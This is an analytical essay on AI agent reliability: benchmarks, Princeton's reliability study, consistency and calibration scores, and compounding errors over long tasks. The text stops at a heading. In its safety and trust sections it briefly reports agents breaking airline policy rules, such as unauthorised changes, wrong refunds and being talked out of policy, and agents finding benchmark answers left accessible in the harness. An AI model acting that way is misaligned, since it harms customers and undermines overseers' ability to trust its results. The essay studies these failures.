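# Whether a new architectural leap could make AI agents reliable in messy real-world settings

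## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing actions in a loop and using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a database. Agents can complete many hard tasks once and still fail the same tasks on the next attempt, which limits how much they can be left to work alone. One argument is that a new idea might make agents reliable, because several times in recent years a new idea has quickly widened what AI systems could do. How plausible this is depends a good deal on what "reliable" and "architectural" mean.

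Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that the thing she ordered last month was wrong and that she wants her money back. She has two recent orders and does not say which one she means. The policy document in the agent's instructions allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, but the shop cut this to 14 days last week and announced the change only on its website. When the agent sends the payment, the database times out, and the error does not show whether the money has gone.

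The case is invented, but most of its parts come from *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used test. Yao and colleagues gave agents a database of orders, tools for reading and changing it, a written policy to follow, and a customer played by another language model. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an agent passes a τ-bench task if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent's messages contain all the information the task called for. The stale policy and the failing database are additions to the τ-bench setup.

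The agent works through the job in a loop. *Frontier Radar #1*, a review of agents in 2026 by the news site The Decoder, describes this loop, drawing on OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent. Software first assembles a prompt from the standing rules, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model responds with either a final reply or a tool call, which is text that names a tool and the values to pass to it. The software runs any tool call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final reply. In the refund case, the model might look up the customer's orders, find two, ask her which one she means, check the delivery date and then call the payment tool.

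The harness is the software around the model. It supplies tools, memory, instructions and checks. The model cannot execute anything itself, and the harness can refuse its requests, for instance by holding any refund above a set sum until a person approves it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stresses in a definition quoted by The Decoder that an agent needs "ground truth" from its environment at each step, such as the result of a tool call. If a refund payment times out, the agent doesn't know whether it went through. The agent may then try again and make the shop pay twice, or report success when the customer has received nothing.

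A shop could avoid some of this with ordinary automation, a script that runs the same steps in the same order every time. Scripts handle routine cases reliably but fail on exceptions. An agent makes its own plan, so it can cope when a customer leaves out the order number, but that freedom also lets it fail in ways no one anticipated.

Almost every leading agent is built on a transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers proposed in 2017. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its central operation, attention, lets it use all the earlier tokens when it processes the latest one. Developers first train the network on next-token prediction. It receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could follow, and training then adjusts its weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) so that the token that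 actually came next gets a higher probability. To write, the system picks one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) outlines how later training adjusts the same network with worked examples and rewards. The system writes tool calls token by token like any other text, and a call that refunds the wrong order can look as fluent as one that refunds the right one.

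### Capability, reliability and messy settings

Capability is what a system can do on a good attempt, and developers usually report it as an average success rate. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, and how limited the harm is when it fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes this division from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A consistent refund agent treats the same request the same way on Monday and Tuesday. A robust one copes when a tool fails, when the database returns its fields in another order, or when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence matches its results, so staff know which cases to check. Safety here means only that the damage stays small when the agent fails.

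The measure of consistency shows how two equally capable agents can differ in reliability. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, take the share *p* of runs that succeed, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average this over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the other half scores 1, while an agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0, though both have an average success rate of 50%. A manager could use the first agent by giving it only the tasks it can do, but choosing tasks wouldn't help with the second, because it is equally likely to fail on all of them.

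Rabanser and colleagues describe all four dimensions as independent of raw capability. That seems right as a warning but not quite right mathematically, at least for consistency. If an agent's chance of succeeding at a task rises from 20% to 50%, it becomes more capable, but its consistency score drops from 0.36 to 0. As its chance rises further to 90% and then 99%, the score climbs to 0.64 and about 0.96. So more capability can make an agent less consistent for a while, but enough of it must eventually make the agent consistent. How close current agents are to that point is an empirical question.

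A messy setting is a workplace with unclear goals, changing conditions, missing information, other people, and errors that cannot always be undone. The refund case has all of these in a mild form. Most tests have few of them. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the usual test result comes from one run in a fixed environment, while companies that use agents migrate their databases and update their tools.

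### The argument in four premises

The argument starts from five advances. Large language models are large transformers trained on huge amounts of text, and they can handle many tasks without separate training for each. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, fine-tunes a model with little compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, fetches relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers. A natively multimodal model is trained on text, images and sometimes sound together from the start. A reasoning model is a language model trained with reinforcement learning (training by reward) to work through intermediate steps before it answers.

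From these the argument runs as follows.

1. *AI has advanced by several sudden steps.* This needs an inference from a list of names to a pattern in history. Anyone who looks back can pick five advances out of hundreds, and has to show that progress really jumped around those five and did not simply continue through them.
2. *Each step removed a limit that had looked stubborn.* The inference here is causal. Early language models knew only what their training data contained, as *From Generative AI to Agentic Systems* recounts, and retrieval gave them access to the rest. But the same years also brought larger models, more data and better software, so the credit that belongs to any single idea is open to dispute.
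3. *Unreliability is such a limit.* This is an analogy. Missing knowledge is a fairly simple lack with a fairly simple remedy. Unreliability has several parts, and they have not moved together: Rabanser and colleagues found that the match between confidence and results had improved noticeably in recent models, while consistency had improved little. One step could remove the whole limit only if its parts share a cause.
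4. *So another step may remove it.* The inference is an induction from past to future. The word "may" makes it safe and also nearly empty, since few people would call such a step impossible. To be of use to someone who has to decide about deploying agents, the conclusion must include how likely the step is, how soon it might come, and why it should bear on reliability and not on something else.

This five-item version of the argument is a reconstruction. Published histories of the field contain its pieces, but their lists differ and they sometimes draw the opposite conclusion. *LLMs: The Fifth Act* (2026), a blog history, follows the pattern of premises 1 and 2 most clearly: cost and shortages of text and chips limit the growth of models, and then new kinds of training bring a "next leap". *From Large AI Models to Agentic AI* (2025), a tutorial for communications engineers, counts the arrival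 of agents as a "substantial leap", which fits poorly with an argument that agents still need one.

A more similar account is *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025), by Sebastian Raschka, an independent researcher who writes textbooks on building language models. *The State Of LLMs 2025* names each year's main focus of development, apart from larger networks and more initial training. For 2022 it names reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers and led to the original ChatGPT. The focus in 2023 was fine-tuning with LoRA. In 2024 it was "mid-training", extra stages between the initial training and the final adjustments that use synthetic, specialised or very long texts. In 2025 it was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind reasoning models, in which a program checks the model's answers, mostly in mathematics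 and code. Raschka expected extensions of that method and more computation per answer in 2026. For 2027 he expected continual learning, which means training a model on new material without starting from scratch.

Both lists include LoRA and reasoning, but Raschka's leaves out retrieval and multimodality. He also draws a different lesson, that progress "is less about a single breakthrough" than about many independent improvements. But he thinks gains in general ability will eventually level off unless researchers keep inventing new training methods or architectures, and he adds that nobody yet knows what these would look like.

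Freethink's 2025 essay *There are no new ideas in AI* comes closest to the argument in form. It lists four breakthroughs (deep neural networks, transformers with language models, learning from human feedback, and reasoning) and argues that each opened a source of data nobody had used at scale before. These were, in order, a large collection of labelled images, the text of the web, human judgements, and programs that can check an answer. On its account, the fifth breakthrough would also come from new data, from video or robots, and explicitly not from "a fancy new type of neural net". So someone can accept that AI has advanced in sudden steps and still reject the claim that the next one will be a new architecture.

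### What counts as architectural

In the strict sense, architecture is the structure of the neural network, not how developers train it or what software surrounds it. By that standard, most of the five advances are not architectural. Large language models do rest on a new network, the transformer. LoRA is a fine-tuning method, and RAG is a system design that puts a search step in front of a model. Natively multimodal models changed mainly what goes into the network and what it learns from, sometimes with added components for images or sound. Reasoning models came from a training method. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by further training an existing model, V3. Raschka reports an estimated computing cost of $294,000 for that step, compared with roughly $5 million for V3's final training run. He also noted that the best models at the end of 2025 were still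 transformers.

Other writers use "architecture" to mean the software around a model rather than the design of the network itself. Renji (2026) argues in *The Agentic Shift* that reliable AI depends on "architecture, not bigger models", by which he means feedback loops, checks and fixed rules around an existing model. The chip maker NVIDIA likewise calls the harness "the architecture surrounding the model" in *Six Agent Harness Capabilities for Higher Model Performance*. In its example of a customer-service agent, a line of ordinary code decides whether an order qualifies for a refund by checking that the parcel arrived no more than 30 days ago, and the language model only sorts and interprets the messages. This would keep the agent from miscounting the days, but it would not help with a rule that changed last week.

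The argument has two versions. The narrow one is that agents will not become reliable in messy settings until a different kind of network replaces or substantially changes the transformer. The broad one is that some new idea, whether a network, a training method or a system design, will make them reliable. In the broad version, an architectural leap is any such idea that quickly changes what AI systems can do.

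History offers little support for the narrow claim, because only one of the five advances clearly fits it. Freethink also reports evidence against it. Researchers spent about a year building a language model on a different network, a state-space model, and it performed about as well as the original transformer when trained on the same data. This evidence is not conclusive, because the experiment used an older and much simpler kind of model and did not test how dependably an agent acts. The broad claim fits the history better but is hard to refute, because almost any later improvement could be counted as the predicted idea. It is specific enough to test only if the leap must be one identifiable change, after which reliability rises fast on tasks where it had been rising slowly.

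### Three rival answers

People who agree that agents are unreliable today can still disagree about the remedy.

- **A leap is needed:** present methods will leave agents undependable in messy settings until some new idea removes the cause.
- **Steady improvement will suffice:** models will go on getting better by known methods, and reliability will rise with their success rates.
- **Better engineering will suffice:** present models are good enough, or nearly so, if the harness around them catches their errors and limits the damage.

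Few writers hold only one of these positions. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes the transition from chatbot to reliable agent as "incomplete" and argues that larger models alone probably won't complete it. It points to better checking and security, and to designs that combine memory, tools and perception. *The Paradigm Shift Toward Persistent Autonomous AI*, another survey, calls for both stronger models and better systems around them.

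The border between a leap and engineering is the hardest to draw. Latimer (2026), in *Why Most AI Breaks in the Real World*, argues that agents fail because they do not learn from their mistakes, and that they need a memory that adapts. He has a stake in this claim, having co-authored a method for agent memory. Such a memory, if it worked, could count as a better harness rather than a leap, because it would leave the network unchanged. But retrieval also left the network unchanged, and it is on the list of past breakthroughs. Anyone who counts retrieval as a leap has to allow that the next one could also come from the software around the model. The broad claim and the engineering answer would then differ only over whether reliability comes from one new idea or many familiar ones.

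## How reliable are AI agents today?

A shop with a refund agent would want to know much more than the agent's average success rate. For example, two agents could both average 75% even if one is erratic, with a 75% chance of success on every task, and the other is predictable, always solving the same three quarters of the tasks and never the rest.

Yao and colleagues, who built τ-bench, distinguish such agents with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* separate attempts. The erratic agent's pass^5 is 0.75⁵, or 24%. The predictable agent's is 75%, because it never fails the tasks it can do. On the (2*p* − 1)² measure, known as outcome consistency, the erratic agent scores 0.25 and the predictable agent scores 1. Some developers instead report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The erratic agent looks better by that measure, scoring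 99.9% over five attempts against the predictable agent's 75%.

If an agent's average success rate is *a* and its attempts are independent, its pass^k must be at least *a* to the power *k* and at most *a*. The erratic agent is at the lower limit and the predictable agent is at the upper one. An average of 75% is therefore compatible with a pass^5 anywhere from 24% to 75%. At an average of 95%, the range is 77% to 95%. The average becomes a better guide to pass^k as it nears 100%, but agents are well short of that on most hard tests.

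Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran repeated tests that can tell such agents apart. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, using two benchmarks. One, GAIA, has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. People typically get more than 90% of them right. The other is the airline part of τ-bench, in which agents change bookings and issue refunds. Another team had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. They ran every task five times under normal conditions. They also ran the tasks with reworded requests, faulty tools and altered interfaces, and asked the agent after each task how confident it was.

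The results are on a public dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The table compares an old, small model with two newer ones on the 26 airline tasks. Its figures come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages. All scores except the success rate run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
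|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Consistency in mix of actions | 0.760 | 0.857 | 0.883 |
| Consistency in order of actions | 0.613 | 0.754 | 0.815 |
| Consistency in use of resources | 0.783 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Robustness to changed interfaces | 0.938 | 0.894 | 0.919 |
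| Robustness to reworded requests | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Brier score | 0.380 | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Compliance with rules | 0.359 | 0.949 | 0.936 |

### Consistency

Across both benchmarks, outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. The agent with the lowest score succeeded about half the time. The weakest agent, which succeeded 17% of the time, scored 0.80 because an agent that nearly always fails also produces consistent outcomes.

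This matters for one of the study's more surprising findings, that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a task. That may well be true, but some of the smaller models' consistency must come from repeated failure.

The published scores give a rough idea of how much each model's results vary between runs. They probably come from three runs of each of the 26 tasks, not five, because GPT-5.5's 79.5% success rate matches 62 successes in 78 attempts but no whole number of successes in 130. The other success rates and outcome scores in the table also fit 78 attempts. If so, Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven tasks, failed at least 16 every time and solved at most three every time. GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks and solved 18 or 19 every time.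 Its pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three runs, would then be 69% or 73%. That is much closer to the 79.5% expected if each task were either always solved or always failed than to the 50% expected if every task had the same chance of success in each run.

Between these two models, the number of tasks with mixed results fell only from seven to five in about two years, and the consistency score reflects this slow progress. But the number of tasks solved every time rose from at most three to 18 or 19, which is a very large improvement for a company deciding what to hand over to an agent.

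The formula also overstates consistency when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task has a true consistency of 0, but its expected score is 0.20 over five runs and 0.33 over three, because by luck it will sometimes succeed on every run or fail on every run. The Princeton team deliberately chose this version to describe the runs they had observed rather than estimate what further runs would give.

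An earlier preprint had a worse error in the same formula, and Princeton University's *Methodology* page still contained that error in March 2026. The formula used an estimate of variance that was too large for the purpose by a factor of *K*/(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of runs. Any task with both successful and failed runs therefore got a negative score, which the software raised to 0. An agent that succeeded in four runs out of five scored 0 on that task, but would score 0.36 under the corrected formula. The final version of the paper acknowledges four readers who independently noticed the mistake.

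The faulty scores still show the share of tasks on which all the runs had the same outcome. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's essay on the preprint, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%, and those figures are shares of this kind. For example, GPT-5.2 with its reasoning effort set to the maximum has an old-style score of 0.538 on Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page, which means that its five runs had the same outcome on 14 of 26 tasks. Its average success rate was 67.7%. Given these two numbers, its pass^5 must have been between 31% and 54%.

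Rabanser and colleagues also compared how the runs reached their results. They measured how similar two runs were in the share of steps that went to each kind of action. To compare the order of actions, they counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of actions into the other's, and divided this by the length of the longer list. To compare resource use, they calculated the relative spread (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of cost, time and number of calls, and scored it as exp(−spread), so a spread of 20% scores 0.82.

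Agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order. Rabanser and colleagues take this as a sign of weak planning. Whether it matters depends on the job. An airline customer won't care in what order the agent looked things up, but someone who has to audit the agent might. An agent that can take several routes may also cope better when one is blocked. The amount of computation agents used on the same question also varied a good deal, especially on GAIA.

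### Robustness

To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues altered three of an agent's conditions, divided its success rate under the altered conditions by its normal success rate, and capped the result at 1.

- *Requests.* GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reworded each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- *Interfaces.* The researchers renamed fields and parameters and changed the formats of data, so that a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM.
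- *Tools.* Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault. Timeouts, server errors and rate limits made up three quarters of these.

Faults and changed interfaces did little harm to most agents. Reworded requests hurt more, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96 on the dashboard. Most leading models handled rewording well on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the tasks. An airline agent has only a few valid actions, so it usually takes the same action even if it slightly misreads the request. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead to a different web search, and the agent then builds on whatever that search returns.

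Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures well but have trouble with wording. One reason may be that the fault test was milder than a real failure, such as a refund payment that times out. In their published code, the software around a tool retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery, before passing an error to the agent. If the experiments followed that code, only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) ended in a fault that the agent had to handle.

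The rewording test has a flaw that favours the agents. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but one of its supposedly equivalent rewordings names Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant.

Dividing by normal accuracy also lets weak agents score well on robustness, because a score near 1 means only that an agent does about as well as usual when conditions change. Claude 3 Haiku has a combined robustness of 0.979 on the airline tasks, slightly above GPT-5.5's 0.973, although it fails four fifths of those tasks under normal conditions.

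### Predictability

After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and Rabanser and colleagues computed three scores from these ratings. Calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches the success rate. With perfect calibration, tasks rated at 80 succeed 80% of the time. To score it, the researchers sorted tasks into bands by confidence, took the gap between mean confidence and success rate in each band, and subtracted the weighted average gap from 1. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination, is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence as a fraction and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

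Early models were often confident in answers that turned out wrong, while the confidence of recent models, especially Anthropic's, matches their accuracy much more closely. Discrimination, or how well an agent's confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, has improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Discrimination scores across both benchmarks ranged from 0.54 to 0.75. The agent with the highest success rate, 80%, scored 0.54, so its ratings were almost useless for finding the fifth of its work that was wrong.

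An agent that gave a rating of 50% after every task would earn a Brier score of 0.75, whatever its results. Claude 3 Haiku (0.380) and GPT-5.2 (0.695) both scored worse than that. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844, but an agent with the same success rate that answered 79.5% every time would score 0.837. So nearly all of GPT-5.5's high score comes from succeeding more often and from ratings that roughly match its overall success rate. Its ratings would give a manager only modest help in choosing which refunds to check.

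### Safety

The safety measures cover how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm this could do. On the airline tasks, the rules covered unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, identity checks and customers who talk the agent out of its policy. GPT-4o read the record of each run and rated the severity of violations as low, medium or high, weighted 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of runs with a violation and the average severity of those violations.

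Rule violations have become much rarer. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 6%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all the models.

The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, but in the dashboard figures, the average weight of a violation was above 0.5, the value for "medium", for nine of the 15 agents. For GPT-5.5 on the airline tasks it was 0.6, so its safety score of 0.962 means that it broke a rule in about one run in 16, usually not trivially. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide a rare disaster. The judge was itself an older language model.

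### The overall trend

The overall score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Across the 15 agents and both benchmarks, it ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, while success rates range from 17% to 80%. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of fast gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton University notes on the dashboard that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The preprint's yearly gains for GAIA were about 0.21 in success rate and 0.03 in reliability. These figures appear in causaLens' *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, but they predate the corrected formula.

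The gains in reliability look small partly because even the worst agent scores 0.69, which left less room for improvement than there was in success rates. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 closed 63% of the gap between Claude 3 Haiku's overall reliability and a perfect score, compared with 74% of the gap in success rate, so reliability lagged, but not dramatically. The evidence for stagnation is much stronger on GAIA than on τ-bench, and GAIA is more open-ended and so closer to a messy setting.

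The average also hides that about three quarters of the difference between the agents with the lowest and highest overall scores comes from predictability. Robustness contributes almost nothing, because nearly every agent already scores above 0.84. Rabanser and colleagues admit that giving each part a third of the weight is a subjective choice, and a company that cares mainly about repeatable results should look at consistency directly. But they fixed their measures before running the experiments, so they couldn't have picked the ones that made progress look slow.

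Reasoning models were generally more reliable than models without reasoning, but their lead in reliability was smaller than their lead in accuracy. They were not much more predictable on GAIA or much more consistent on τ-bench. This is the only part of the study that bears directly on a past breakthrough, and it suggests that reasoning improved reliability but did not transform it. The comparison is loose because the reasoning models were mostly newer and differed from the others in many other ways.

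### How far the results can be trusted

Two benchmarks are a narrow base of evidence. There are only 26 airline tasks, so a different result on one of them changes an agent's airline success rate by almost four percentage points.

Measured reliability also depends on the quality of the tasks. Princeton University published results for GPT-5.2 at maximum effort on all 50 airline tasks, including the 24 with errors. Its success rate was 51.6%, compared with 67.7% on the verified tasks, and its predictability was 0.65, compared with 0.78. A wrong answer key makes a correct and confident agent look both incapable and overconfident. GAIA had the opposite problem, because agents in earlier runs could find the correct answers in a file the harness had left accessible or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. The researchers closed these routes for the final version.

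The study used only one harness for each benchmark, and another might have given quite different results. The Princeton group saw this happen on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. According to *HAL*, Princeton University's general leaderboard for agents, Claude Opus 4.5 did drastically better once the researchers replaced their own harness with one based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. After also correcting some grading errors by hand, they declared the benchmark solved. The gain was in accuracy, so it doesn't show how consistency would change. Still, a company with a better harness might get more reliable agents from the same models than the study did.

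These scores also don't measure what engineers normally mean by reliability, which is the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues accept this definition for aircraft and reactors but argue that it can't yet be applied to agents. People haven't agreed on what counts as a failure when an agent reaches the right result by an unsafe route, and nobody can list in advance the requests and websites an agent will encounter. An overall reliability score of 0.89 is therefore not a probability, and it is much more useful for comparing agents than for deciding whether one is good enough for a given job.

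### Whether enough capability would make reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue in an appendix that reliability needs separate attention. They accept that enough capability would eventually make an agent consistent, but say this matters little in practice, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tests and researchers keep designing harder ones. If two imperfect agents have the same success rate, one can still be predictable and the other erratic, and only the predictable one can work safely behind simple guardrails.

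The point about harder tests is weaker than the rest. A shop owner who wants agents to handle refunds cares about their success rate on refunds, not on a more difficult benchmark. That rate could approach 100% while agents still fail at harder tasks. So for any fixed job, the objection may eventually turn out right, and the question is how high the success rate has to be.

Rabanser and colleagues write in their essay that high-stakes autonomous work requires a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999%. If the shop handles 10,000 refunds a month, a 99% success rate means 100 mistakes a month, 99.9% means ten, and 99.999% means about one a year. The lower rates might be fine for small refunds, which a person can correct afterwards, but not for an agent that can delete the order database. The required rate also rises when a job has many steps that must all succeed.

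How soon agents could become reliable depends on the shape of the trend. The essay notes that if the preprint's trend line continued straight, agents would reach full reliability in about three years, but it rejects that assumption. It predicts that each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before, so that going from 99% to 99.9% takes as much work as going from 90% to 99%. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the essay calls its findings tentative. The prediction seems more plausible than a straight line, since a score with a maximum of 1 can't rise that way for ever. Even if it is right, agents will keep getting more reliable as long as the work continues, and the argument that a leap is needed requires that the work stop producing gains.

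### Models released since May 2026

The Princeton results only cover models through May 2026. The newest systems are considerably more capable, but there is less public evidence on them, and most of it is average success rates.

τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, lets both the agent and the simulated customer use tools. OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models, publishes a *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard* that includes some of the latest systems, but an older model, GPT-5.1, has the highest score, 80.0%. A copy of the leaderboard lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 79.9%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 79.2% and Claude Opus 5 at 78.8%. Ling 3.1 Flash, a much cheaper model, has 79.3%. Models that differ this much in price and age all stop near 80%, most likely because of a limit in the test, perhaps more faulty tasks, and not because progress has stalled.

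The copy also lists standard deviations of 2.6 percentage points for Claude Fable 5 and 1.3 for Claude Fable 5.1. If these describe the spread between repeats of the whole test, they are mildly encouraging. An agent with an 80% chance of passing each of 50 tasks, the size of the original airline set, would have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points between repeats. A smaller spread would mean that the models mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks each time. This is weak evidence, because a standard deviation calculated from a few repeats is very uncertain, and it does not replace pass^k.

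Average pass rates are much lower on harder work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 long professional tasks from 55 sub-industries, and the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of them. Claude Opus 5.5 passes 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%. The leaderboard gives one pass rate per model, which isn't enough to calculate pass^5. Claude Opus 5.5's pass^5 could be as high as 43.4% if it always solves the same tasks, or as low as 1.5% if every attempt at every task has an independent 43.4% chance of success.

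## Why do small errors matter so much on long tasks?

On a long task, one mistake that nobody repairs can spoil all the work around it, and each extra step is another chance to make one. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and must get them all right. Its chance of completing two steps is *p* × *p*, and its chance of completing *n* steps is *pⁿ*. Setting *pⁿ* equal to a required success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives the length of the longest task it can do at that rate:

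*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

An agent with 99% accuracy per step can complete a task of about 69 steps half the time, but it can complete only a one-step task 99% of the time. At 99.9% accuracy, the figures are 693 steps and 10. So an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can do tasks about ten times as long, but the tasks it can complete 99% of the time are still only about a seventieth as long as those it can complete half the time.

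This is one way steady progress could look like a leap. On a test of single steps, a rise from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show. On a job with 500 steps, the same rise takes the success rate from 0.7% to 61%, and cutting errors to one in 10,000 steps takes it to 95%. Someone who saw only the 500-step results might look for a breakthrough, even if developers had just kept removing errors at the usual pace.

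*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to argue that short tests can make progress seem to slow down when it hasn't. Doubling the 50% task length from 64 steps to 128 requires accuracy per step to rise by about half a percentage point. Doubling it from 512 steps to 1,024 requires a rise of less than a tenth of a point.

### LeCun's argument and the reply

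Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same formula about autoregressive models, which write token by token. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, his slides say each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer.

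If one token in 1,000 were wrong and any wrong token ruined the answer, a 5,000-token answer would be right only 0.7% of the time. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before a correct answer, so either errors must be much rarer than that or the models must recover from many of them. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a post on Stanford's computer science website, accepts LeCun's algebra but questions whether errors in real systems are independent and unrecoverable. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts that LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption.

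If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and fixes 90% of those errors, only 0.1% of steps end in a lasting error. The formula then gives a 50% task length of about 693 steps instead of 69, the same as if the agent had made a tenth as many errors and fixed none.

An agent has to notice an error while it can still correct it. A refund agent that opens the wrong order may notice that the item doesn't match the customer's description, but noticing may not help if it has already sent the money.

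The formula also applies to a person who has to get 500 steps right. So compounding alone can't show that autoregressive models are especially unreliable. LeCun would also need to show that they make more errors per step than the alternatives, or correct fewer of them.

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that the compounding argument assumes training has produced a model that predicts the next token accurately, so that errors only build up later. They find that in certain kinds of tasks, training can fail to produce such a model. The weakness is then in *p* itself, even on short tasks.

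### How errors lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model only had to repeat this simple instruction, so it didn't need to plan or know anything.

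The test covered seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion weights, which were told to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. An agent with constant accuracy would do that badly only if it got about one step in 22 wrong from the start, so accuracy was falling as the task went on.

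The conversation's growing length could explain this, and so could the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy was lower than on turn 1 even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length did some harm. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Much of a language model's training teaches it to continue a text in the most likely way, so a run of wrong totals may make another wrong total more likely.

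Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, had almost no trouble with a long but correct history, but they still did worse when the history contained errors.

Reasoning did solve the problem in this test. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were as accurate on turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Or the models may have approached each turn afresh because the software deleted their reasoning from earlier turns. Removing old history also helped models without reasoning, which is some evidence for the second cause. Ordinary software could do that with no new training. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

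Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not do four additions when it had to answer immediately, while its reasoning version, R1, did over 100. At an 80% success rate, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5's accuracy would be about 99.99% per step and Claude Sonnet 4's about 99.95%, so a difference of about 0.04 percentage points per step would be enough for GPT-5 to complete five times as many steps.

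A change in training did bring something like a leap on this narrow skill, but it is less clear how far that carries over to agents. Sinha and colleagues say that success at their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, because real tasks have many possible actions and often several correct plans. They also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including GAIA. They describe their results as facts about current models rather than transformers in general, although Qwen3-Next, which mixes standard attention with another mechanism, did better than larger models that use only standard attention.

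### METR's time horizons

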